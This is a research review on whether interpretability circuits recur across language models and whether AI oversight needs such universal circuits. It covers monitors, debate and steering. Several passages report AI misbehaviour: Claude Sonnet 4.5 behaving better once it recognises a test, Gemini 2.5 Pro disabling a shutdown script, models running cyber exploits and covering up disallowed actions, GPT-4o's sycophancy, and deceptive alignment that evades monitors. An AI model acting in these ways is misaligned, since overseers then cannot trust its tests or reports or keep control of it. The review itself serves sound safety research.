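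Ablating one type of head at a time is a poor way to tell which types a model uses. When Xu ablated only the name movers in Pythia 1B, accuracy rose by 7 points. When Xu ablated the S-inhibition heads as well, accuracy fell to 53 points below the original level and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one. Ablating the name movers alone didn't reveal their contribution because other heads could make up for it, as the backup heads do in GPT-2-small. Two models with the same circuit could therefore give different ablation results because one has better backups.

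Xu reports that GPT-2-small prefers the right name on only 57% of the prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original IOI study. The prompts or the testing procedure must differ, and this could affect the results for the other models too.

Neither Xu nor Bhardia and colleagues compared retrained copies of the same model, so they can't tell how much of the variation comes from the developer. The developer's share could be much smaller than it seems, since the number of heads that carry the IOI answer also varied widely between the ten retrained copies of Pythia-160M. OLMo and OLMoE come from the same developer, yet they differ from each other as much as either differs from Pythia.

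### Same steps in different places

Some studies find similarities between models from different developers when they compare patterns larger than individual heads. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines how models follow a rule in the prompt such as "if a condition holds, give this answer; otherwise give that one". Two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 8B all test the condition first, a little over halfway through their layers, and then select the answer. Testing the condition and producing the answer happen within two layers of each other in Gemma 3 4B, but seven layers apart in Qwen3 8B.

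*Beyond Patching* (2026) groups 12 tasks by how similar their circuits are and gets nearly the same groups for GPT-2-small and Pythia-160M. For example, two tasks that involve comparing numbers are in the same group in both models. But the heads that many tasks share are in the first three layers of GPT-2-small and in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia-160M. The evidence that these shared heads matter is weaker for Pythia-160M.

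*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) builds a tree of tasks for each model, placing two tasks close together if their circuits do well or badly on the same tasks. The trees for Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 2B agree closely, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Llama 3.1 8B's tree agrees much less with the others, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.59. Gemma matches the Qwen models about as well as they match each other, so having the same developer doesn't reliably predict which models are alike.

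Similar groupings are only weak evidence of similar circuits. Two tasks about comparing numbers have similar inputs and answers, so any model might reuse the same parts for both, even if those parts differ between models.

### One grammatical axis in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, presents the strongest evidence that models from different developers have something in common internally. The study covers three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Schiffman looks for an "algorithmic core" rather than for attention heads. The core is a small set of directions in a model's activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task.

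The main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The key to the cabinets", a model should prefer "is" to "are". Schiffman scores each prompt by adding the logits of "are" and "were" and subtracting those of "is" and "was", so that a high score means a plural verb. The method then takes four steps:

1. Record the activations at the last token in one layer for 600 prompts, and subtract their average. Call the resulting table H, with one row for each prompt.
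2. For each prompt, calculate how much the score would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. Call this table of sensitivities J.
3. Multiply the two tables to get HJᵀ, and use a standard technique called singular value decomposition to find the directions in which activations both vary between prompts and affect the score. Keep the strongest few.
4. Test these directions by keeping only them, removing them, or reversing the activation along them.

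Suppose activations vary by 10 units along one direction, which represents the sentence's topic and has no effect on the verb. They don't vary along a second direction, which would have a large effect if they did. They vary by 3 units along a third, and each unit changes the score by 2. Multiplying variation by effect gives 0, 0 and 6, so the method picks the third direction. Selecting by variation alone would pick the first.

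A single direction was enough for subject-verb agreement in every model. Schiffman measured performance as the probability that a plural prompt scores higher than a singular one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Intervention | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Keep only the axis | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Remove the axis | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Reverse the axis | 0.02 to 0.09 |

Reversing the axis while a model generated text freely also produced errors such as "all men is created equal". The reversal affected verbs that were not part of the score, which suggests that the axis represents grammatical number in general.

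Performance is well below chance when the axis is removed, so the rest of the activation still contains information that favours the wrong verb. Each prompt contains a second noun of the opposite grammatical number, such as "cabinets" after "key", and without the axis the model may make the verb agree with that noun.

#### How the axes line up

Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so Schiffman compared the positions of prompts along each model's axis rather than the directions themselves. After choosing signs so that plural pointed the same way in each model, Schiffman correlated these positions across prompts for pairs of models. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

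Some of this agreement is inevitable, because each axis separates singular from plural. Suppose two models placed plural prompts at +1 and singular prompts at −1 on average, with unrelated random variation around each (a standard deviation of 0.5). Their correlation would be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, even though they agreed only on which prompts were plural. Schiffman checked for this by removing the part of each position that could be predicted from the grammatical number of the two nouns. The remaining correlations were positive, so the models also agree to some extent on which prompts are more strongly singular or plural.

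#### A shared axis and a shared circuit

Models that share an axis, or any other representation, may still compute the result in different ways. One might use a single attention head to carry the grammatical number of "key" to the last token, while another combines several partial clues in its MLP blocks.

The location of these axes makes this limitation more serious. Schiffman chose the layer where reversing the axis had the largest effect, which was in the last eighth of every model and at the very end of two. Any model that chooses the right verb needs some direction close to the output that separates "is" from "are". The output weights for those words don't fully account for the axis, since removing the direction given by those weights did not disrupt the task in the same way. But a match this late provides little evidence about the earlier steps, where circuits are most likely to differ.

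Schiffman's results on IOI come closer to showing a shared circuit because they cover two stages of the computation. One core is at the second "John", where the model can detect the repeated name, and the other is at the final "to", where it gives the answer. The two cores together have 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Reversing either one makes the model rank the wrong name higher, and removing both brings performance close to chance.

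Schiffman then fitted a linear map that predicts how the core at "to" changes when the core at "John" changes. A map fitted to the same model explained 77% of that change on average. A map taken from another model and translated through the two models' natural activations explained 60%, and it explained nothing when the translation was scrambled. So both the information at each stage and the relation between the two stages recur in models from different developers.

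This satisfies part of what Trott calls the relational axis, but it doesn't show which heads and MLP blocks connect the two stages, because many arrangements of components can produce the same linear map. Models could therefore pass similar information between the same two positions through different heads, so Schiffman's results are compatible with Xu's. Schiffman accepts this distinction and argues that researchers should look for what is preserved between models instead of the circuits, which may be specific to each model.

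Knowing the axis is enough to detect or change a model's choice of verb, but predicting which unusual sentences the model will get wrong requires knowing how the circuit sets the value along that axis.

### Which parts of code get their own neurons

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, splits the question of universality into three. The study compares two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs.

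For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active on every prompt containing it, then excluded those that were also active when its keyword appeared elsewhere, such as the word "for" in a comment. If 200 neurons are active for real loops and 150 of them are also active for the word elsewhere, the remaining 50, a quarter of the set, are specific to the construct.

The two models had specific neurons for largely the same constructs. When Wilam ranked the constructs by their fraction of specific neurons, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. The sets of neurons also developed differently from layer to layer. For six Python constructs, including "import" and "break", Qwen's sets grew suddenly in layers 2 and 3, while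 DeepSeek's stayed almost empty until layers 10 to 12.

Wilam uses "circuit" to mean a set of neurons without the connections between them, so these circuits cannot show whether the models use the same steps. The agreement on "what" may also come partly from the programming languages. Wilam reports that a construct has fewer specific neurons when its keyword is ambiguous, and a word like "for" is ambiguous in ordinary English regardless of the model. Wilam tested causal effects only in Qwen on Python. Of the seven constructs in the main results, four clearly passed, two passed narrowly and one failed.

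There is good evidence that a monitor or edit tuned to layer 18 of Qwen would be in the wrong place in DeepSeek, even for a construct that has specific neurons in both models.

### Shared circuits in vision models

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues look for shared circuits directly. They train one set of features to describe several layers of two image classifiers together, then find the features each model needs to recognise a class such as "rabbit". For each pair of models, a few hundred features shared by both circuits gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit.

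In that second group, the models' features match but their circuits don't. The researchers also used the shared features to transfer a class from one model to another without training the second model further, which is a more demanding test than finding a correlation. But their method extends cross-layer transcoders, so it may also tend to find shortcuts, and the shared features could misrepresent how one or both models work.

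### What recurred and what varied

The table lists the level (behaviour, representations, algorithm or components) at which each comparison provides evidence of agreement. Several studies didn't test every level, so the models in a row may also agree at levels it doesn't list.

| Study | Models | What recurred | What varied | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia at several sizes | Main steps of IOI, types of head and when they form | Individual heads, circuit size | Algorithm |
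| Wang and colleagues | Pythia and Mamba | Most features, the steps of induction | Components, the token at which the model stores a pair | Representations and algorithm |
| Venkatesh | Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Ability to do most of the tasks | Number and location of critical heads | Behaviour |
| Bhardia and colleagues | Four Qwen models | One or two important heads at similar relative depth | Number of important heads | Algorithm, probably |
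| Bhardia and colleagues | Qwen, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 | High accuracy | Where the signal appears, how concentrated it is | Behaviour |
| Xu | Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE | Preference for the right name | Type of head that does most damage when ablated | Behaviour |
| *Test, then Route* | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | Testing a condition before choosing an answer | Distance between the steps | Algorithm |
| Schiffman | GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 | Axis for grammatical number, relation between two stages of IOI | Size of the IOI cores | Representations, and part of an algorithm |
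| Wilam | Qwen-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder | Which constructs have specific neurons | Layers, growth from layer to layer | Representations, loosely |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | Pairs of vision models | Features that give most of the circuits' accuracy | Which other shared features each circuit uses | Representations, and probably algorithm |

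## Whether scalable oversight depends on universal circuits

Models from different developers can take the same broad steps through a task but use different components for them. Bali and colleagues think variation of this kind matters for safety. In their abstract, they call the robustness of circuits across training runs "an essential yet underappreciated prerequisite for scalable oversight". They also say their findings help show how far people can monitor AI systems from the inside. These claims differ, because most work on scalable oversight doesn't involve looking inside a model.

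### Oversight and monitoring

Scalable oversight usually means supervising AI systems on work that people can't fully judge. A teacher can check a model's answer to a school science question, but few people could check a program of 100,000 lines, and nobody could do so for every program a model writes. Developers commonly train models by having people rate the models' answers. If the raters can't tell a sound program from a flawed one, this training rewards flawed programs that look sound.

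Debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, is a standard example of scalable oversight. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and the developer trains each copy to win. Suppose the question is whether the long program has a security flaw. One copy says it has none. The other replies that one function never checks the length of a password. The first copy points to an earlier function that does check it, and the second describes a route through the program that skips the earlier function. The judge can now settle the question by reading a few lines. Researchers hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, so that judges can decide questions they could not answer alone. Debate can fail if one copy persuades the judge of something false, or if both copies miss the same flaw.

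Scalable oversight, in the usual sense of the term, does not require universal circuits. In a debate, for example, the judge reads arguments and code rather than the model's activations. The procedure would be the same if the model had no circuits in common with any other model, or none that anyone could recognise.

White-box monitoring is closer to what Bali and colleagues mean. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes it as inspecting a model's internal activations directly. Black-box methods use only the model's outputs and written reasoning. A white-box monitor might calculate a score from the residual stream as the model writes a program, and alert a person when the score suggests the model has detected a flaw it hasn't mentioned. Such an alert could help the judge in a debate, but a developer can use either debate or white-box monitoring on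 its own.

Bali and colleagues didn't test either one in their experiments. They found that attention patterns varied most between refits in the middle layers, but they did not use any head or circuit to catch bad behaviour. Their results therefore can't show whether unstable heads make bad behaviour harder to catch, and the connection to oversight rests on an argument rather than on these experiments.

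### The argument step by step

The argument seems to need three premises:

1. To supervise very capable systems, people have to look inside them.
2. What people find inside has to take the form of circuits.
3. People can rely on a circuit only if it holds across models.

If all three are true, people can't supervise very capable systems unless circuits hold across models. "Across models" could mean across refits, which Bali and colleagues tested, or across developers, a much stricter requirement.

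It is easier to accept that looking inside a model helps, that circuits are one useful thing to look for, and that a finding is more credible when it recurs. But these weaker premises only support the claim that universal circuits would be useful. Calling them a prerequisite requires defending the stronger premises, which contain "have to" and "only if".

### Can people oversee a model from the outside?

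Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can learn more from this text than from the answer alone, but it is becoming less informative, which has strengthened the case in 2026 for examining models' internal computation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

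The Claude result is about what the model can do, and does not show that it conceals harmful plans. But it makes a harmless-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that the model has no such plan. An overseer who finds no plan in the text learns much less if the model can work out a complicated plan within its layers than if it must write down the steps to carry the plan out.

Tests of behaviour can also make a model look safer than it is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intends, unexpectedly dropped to 0%. This happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Lindsey's team weakened the model's internal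 signal for being in a test, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

Barez and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of safety measures based on behaviour. They argue that neither training on human ratings nor red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training or testing and differently afterwards.

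Yet even researchers who favour interpretability rely mostly on behaviour for now. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, he would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing by large teams of people and AI systems, and would rely mainly on their assessment in the near term. His example is the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour and found its causes by informal analysis, as far as the public knows without finding a circuit for it. Changes to the later stages of training and to the model's standing instructions fixed it.

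Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that the machine would shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like resistance to human control. The team expected white-box methods to need a lot of resources on so large a model, so they first read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

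People could read the evidence in both cases, because flattery is visible in the output and Gemini's written reasoning showed the conflict between its instructions. The same approach might fail on a model that detects that it is being tested or does the relevant reasoning without writing it down. Potts himself expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, and he would invest in interpretability to prepare.

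The disagreement is mostly about when overseers will need to look inside models, and for which failures. The evidence from 2026 supports looking inside for failures that leave little trace in the text, but it doesn't show that supervising every kind of work requires it. Even if the chain of thought became useless, overseers could still examine the files an agent changes and the commands it runs, restrict what it can access, or use debate to check what it produces.

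### Does the inside view have to consist of circuits?

The Sonnet 4.5 case is a good argument for looking inside a model, but it is an equally good argument against needing circuits to do so. Lindsey's team used a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the gist of the prompts as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". In symbols:

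v = activation on the test prompt − activation on the real-user prompt

new activation = old activation − s × v

The number s sets the strength of the change. If the two activations were (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), v would be (3, 0, −1). With s = 1, an activation of (5, 2, 1) would then become (2, 2, 2). The calculation doesn't show which heads recognise a test or which later components respond to the signal. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says years of work towards a near-complete understanding of models were no use for this problem.

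Steering can have side effects, so the vector might have caused the bad behaviour by disrupting something else in the model rather than by stopping it from recognising the test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this a core difficulty. They also report that several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring back the bad behaviour, so the 8% figure depends on which vector the researchers used.

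#### The case against circuits

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the general case against circuits in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers. They compare a large model to the weather. Meteorologists predict storms from large-scale patterns rather than by following every molecule, because systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts are easier to understand that way.

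Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that researchers want explanations detailed enough to be accurate and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, roughly a billionth of the space. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, developers could replace the model with something far smaller. Any explanation that people can follow must therefore leave things out. They expect it to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

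Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components involved in one task. The work took months, and the components did less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from this kind of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent".

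They recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers look for the pattern that corresponds to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. The essay lists several uses that supporters of this approach have already tried, including making models more honest, harder to attack, and unable to use dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he isn't a neutral judge of the two approaches.

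The argument from size is limited because, although no paragraph can describe a whole model, an overseer may only need to know about the parts that produce one kind of behaviour. The objection also applies to representation engineering, since one direction in a model's activations is an even shorter summary than a circuit and can miss unusual cases just as easily. The record is the better argument, but it could change. Cammarata now thinks the outlook for reverse-engineering models may be far better than he had feared.

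Bali and colleagues cite the essay in their introduction, and one of their results gives it some support. They found that the residual stream varied less across refits than the attention heads did, though part of that gap may come from how they measured it. Anyone who wants a monitor to work on several refits therefore has a reason to read the stream, as top-down methods do, without tracing which heads wrote to it.

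#### Google DeepMind's change of direction

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation into a list of readable features. They measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed the activations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now say they learned little this way, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would let people do.

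Researchers learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. One prediction was that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary classifier, but it generally did not. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, steering vectors and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, worked better.

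In December 2025, the team announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". Under the new approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future systems and find a proxy task, a measurable version of that problem in a current model. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group tries to uncover it. They try the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail.

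Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe reverse-engineering as one bet among several and say it might succeed with more time and money. But they deny that people need it to make models safer, and they want to judge it by the same standard as everything else, which is whether it helps with a task.

They advise against treating very small language models such as GPT-2-small as a generally useful setting, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. This matters for universality because much of the evidence for universal circuits comes from GPT-2-small and models not much bigger.

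Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on the post argues that people who choose their research for its foreseeable benefits are less likely to make important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially before they had worked them out. This is a fair defence of basic research on circuits, but it is hard to call a discovery a prerequisite for anything if nobody can foresee it.

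#### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic had been the most prominent supporter of the ambitious programme. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the interpretability team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact, which is close to a definition of circuit research. It now puts more of its effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main applied projects are monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the root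 causes of unwanted behaviour.

One reason is that investigators now have real incidents to study. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators need to find out what in the situation led the model to act as it did, and explain this to the public. They may be able to do this without tracing the whole computation.

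The update is weaker evidence against circuits than it might appear, because Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgent needs than with any failure of the earlier research, and the team is continuing its basic science. Shone and Dunlap also published their study of single neurons at Anthropic only ten days before the update, so work on a model's smallest parts hasn't stopped there. A company's priorities also reflect what its researchers expect to be useful soon, which may differ from what they will need for much more capable systems. Still, two leading laboratories now do safety work on the inside of their models without a full account of the circuits, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that an inside view of a model has to consist of circuits.

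#### Tools that can fail without anyone noticing

Supporters of circuits can reply that a tool with no known mechanism may fail without any sign. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a good test of this reply, because they produce explanations that anyone can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study together. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original.

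During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, even though it had not written this. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could learn to use a phrase such as "suspects a test" as a private code for something else without making the reconstruction any worse.

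*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular statement in the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the cases from their audit with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These results show that the descriptions are often useful, but an overseer can't use them to tell whether a particular description is false.

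The same problem affects simpler monitors. Nanda, Engels and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would get an excellent score on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. Researchers could expose this fault by testing the detector on more varied lies, but only if they had examples of the kind it misses. If they knew what the detector responds to inside the model, they could predict the failure without such examples.

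A circuit can help predict where a model will fail. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to work out which lists the model would close wrongly, and the model made those mistakes. But circuits can also mislead people without warning. In Drori's experiments, small, accurate circuits misrepresented the model they came from. Knowing the mechanism is therefore most useful as a check on other tools when examples of the failure are rare or don't exist yet. This gives overseers a good reason to study circuits alongside other methods, but not a reason to think that oversight requires them.

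### Does a finding have to hold across models?

Suppose a company finds a circuit that becomes active when its model writes code it has not tested, and uses the circuit as a monitor. The weights do not change after training ends, so every copy of the model that the company runs has the same circuit. If the circuit passes demanding tests on the kinds of input the model receives in use, the monitor has a sound basis. The company could keep using it even after learning that a refit does the same job with different heads, because the monitor runs on the original model. If the company trains that model further, it should test the circuit again, even if every other model has the same circuit.

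The medical example that Bali and colleagues use leads to the opposite conclusion because it involves a different kind of claim. Their hypothetical team wants to use the circuit to learn about a disease, whereas a monitor depends only on a claim about the model being monitored. Bali and colleagues also mention finance, nuclear power and healthcare, where a single failure could do serious damage. High stakes call for stronger evidence, but the most relevant evidence would come from more tests on the model in use.

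#### Studying each model afresh

If circuits don't carry over between models, overseers could study each new model from scratch, and AI systems might do most of the work. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire already use AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Steinhardt (2026) has a more ambitious plan at Transluce, an organisation that investigates and evaluates AI systems. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, he proposes an "oversight assistant" that could answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, or whether its chain of thought affects its answers.

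The plan has three stages:

1. Train an AI system on a large and varied collection of experiments on one "subject model".
2. Train it further on oversight tasks whose answers researchers can verify.
3. Train it to answer questions about the subject model in ordinary language.

The assistant should turn each question into something testable, produce data that meets the test, and do this in a way that people have good reason to trust. Steinhardt published the plan in July 2026 as a vision, with a programme of work to find out whether it is feasible. The plan doesn't require the subject model to share circuits with any other model.

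Universality could still affect how well the plan works. The assistant learns from experiments on one subject model, so a new subject model would need new experiments. The assistant might need only a few if the two models work similarly, but if they don't, what it learned from the old model could even lead it to wrong answers about the new one.

In reply to the idea of automatic study, Trott argued that researchers would end up with descriptions of many models and no vocabulary for comparing them. If an automated tool produced 5,000 descriptions of mechanisms in an old model and 5,000 in its replacement, overseers would need some way of matching the two lists to find the new mechanisms and examine those first. But the need to compare models does not show that the models are alike. A good method of comparison would be just as useful for finding out that most of the second list is new. With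 enough time, overseers could also go through the second list without comparing it with anything.

#### The cost of starting again

Time is the main difficulty, because developers now release new models every few weeks. The value of universality depends on how long a full study takes, how long it takes to check whether an old finding still holds, and how often it does. Let C be the cost of a full study, c the cost of a check, and p the probability that the finding holds in the next model. If a failed check means starting again, then for n models:

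cost of studying each model afresh = nC

cost of checking the old finding first = C + (n − 1) × (c + (1 − p)C)

Checking first is cheaper whenever c is less than p × C. Here are three invented cases with ten models:

| Full study (C) | Check (c) | Chance that the finding holds (p) | Studying each afresh | Checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 days | 80% | 600 days | 213 days |
| 60 days | 5 days | 5% | 600 days | 618 days |
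| 2 days | 1 day | 80% | 20 days | 14.6 days |

In the first case, circuits usually carry over, and checking for a known circuit before doing a full study saves 387 working days. In the second case, circuits rarely carry over, so the checks waste time. In the third case, automation makes a full study so quick that universality saves less than six days over ten models.

Delay may matter more than the total amount of work. If a developer replaces its model after six weeks, a study that takes 60 working days ends six weeks too late to help oversee it. A check that takes five working days leaves five weeks to use the result. Researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, which suggests that manual studies of large models can easily take too long. Gao and colleagues needed only about a day per circuit, but they used small models that they had trained to have simple circuits.

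Knowledge of methods may carry over to new models even where circuits don't. Nanda, Engels and colleagues expect most insights into today's models to be of little direct use for future systems, and they value such work mainly for showing which techniques succeed. A team that has learned how to find and test a circuit reliably could do it again in the next model, even if the circuit there were different.

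### Circuits that recur can still be misdescribed

Even if a circuit recurs in every model, people may be wrong about what it does. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their small networks multiplied matrices to combine shuffles. Later work found that networks of the same kind did something more limited. The networks were alike in the relevant respect, but their similarity had not helped correct the description.

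Poorly chosen test inputs can repeatedly produce the same mistaken description. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron shared an obvious pattern. When they used a second collection of text, quite different sentences activated the neuron most, and the pattern disappeared. If researchers had studied similar neurons in ten models using only the first collection, they might have found the pattern ten times and taken this as confirmation.

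In an extreme case, a method gives similar results for different models because its output hardly depends on the model. The essay's example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that are supposed to have influenced an image classifier. In 2020, researchers set various layers of a classifier to random values and found that the maps barely changed. Such a method would produce very similar maps for two trained classifiers even if they worked differently. To rule this out, researchers who report that a circuit recurs should also apply their method to networks with random weights, where it should find nothing.

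Shared mistakes are also more dangerous for oversight than separate ones. If several developers each build a monitor around the same universal circuit and misunderstand it in the same way, an input that gets past one monitor will probably get past the others too. If each developer had studied its own model and made its own mistakes, the monitors would be less likely to miss the same inputs.

### What is left of the prerequisite claim

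None of the three premises holds in the strict form that the argument needs. Universality is still useful where people use circuits to oversee AI systems. It reduces the work, because a short test can sometimes replace a full study. It also makes findings easier to check, because outside researchers can't examine a company's private model but can look for the same circuit in an open one. Finding it makes the company's report more credible. If they don't find it, the company may still be right, but the researchers have a specific question to ask. Universality is necessary only when people draw conclusions about a model that nobody has examined.

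Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably reject even the modest claim, since they doubt that circuits are worth even the least effort that studying them is likely to take. Steinhardt's plan suggests a different doubt, that if an AI system can investigate each model quickly and reliably, universality may save too little work to matter.

The DeepMind team's standard would be a practical test. Researchers could hide a flaw in a new model and ask two groups of auditors to find it, giving only one group circuits from earlier models. If that group found the flaw sooner or more often than the other group, using probes, steering vectors and the chain of thought, universality would have measurable value for oversight. The test would also have to include circuits that don't carry over to the new model, because auditors who trust an outdated circuit might do worse than auditors who have none.

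## What to check before relying on a circuit finding

How much evidence a circuit finding needs depends on its intended use. The five uses below range from describing a single model to drawing conclusions about the world, such as how a disease works.

| Use | What has to be true | Universality needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing one model | The circuit accounts for the behaviour in that model | None |
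| Monitoring one fixed model | The circuit also works on the inputs the model receives in use, including unusual ones | None |
| Carrying a finding to a fine-tuned version or a successor | The circuit survives further training or, if the successor starts from scratch, recurs across refits and small changes of recipe | Some |
| Carrying a finding from a small model to a frontier model | The circuit recurs despite a large difference in size, and usually in architecture and data too | More |
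| Drawing conclusions about the world | The circuit recurs across refits, architectures and separately collected data, and evidence from outside the models supports it | Most |

Which parts of a finding must carry over also depends on how it is used. A monitor that reads particular heads works only if those heads keep the same function, while an explanation requires only that the steps stay the same.

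### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. It starts from the base model's weights, so every head keeps its number and researchers can look for the same heads in both versions.

The newest evidence comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, in which Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models pick up arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. If a dozen lines label complaints "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo", the model labels a new complaint "bar". In the base version of Qwen3 4B, Gao and Gao identified 189 of the 1,152 heads as the ones that produce the answer at the final position. Without a new search, they then left the same heads unchanged in the instruction-tuned version and replaced the other heads' output at that position with output from other prompts.

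With invented labels, the 189 heads did at least as well as the full model, while a random set of the same size did worse. With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", they preserved 79% of the model's tendency to follow the examples, compared with nearly all of it in the base model. That tendency was about 2.5 times as strong as in the base model, and so was the competing tendency to follow the words' normal meanings. An alarm threshold set on the base model would therefore need recalibrating, even though the heads are the same. The test covers only one pair of models on a narrow task and leaves out the earlier steps of the circuit.

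*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows, through several stages of training, a circuit that makes models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they have without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Most base models already followed such hints in plain text. Training a base model on about 200 ordinary examples of assistant replies, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format too.

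The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between a model from before this stage and one from after it, in the six layers just below the circuit's first heads. This moved each model's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Changes outside a circuit's heads can therefore alter how strongly it acts, so a developer can't rule out a change in its strength by checking only those heads' weights.

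A circuit found in one version of a model may not work in another, even when the two versions have similar circuits. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. The circuits in base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66% of their edges. But when the researchers used the tuned model's ranking to choose edges for the base Qwen2.5 7B, faithfulness for low anchors fell from 0.917 to 0.291. Transfer was often much better for high anchors. The paper recommends that people who intervene on such circuits check them again after further training.

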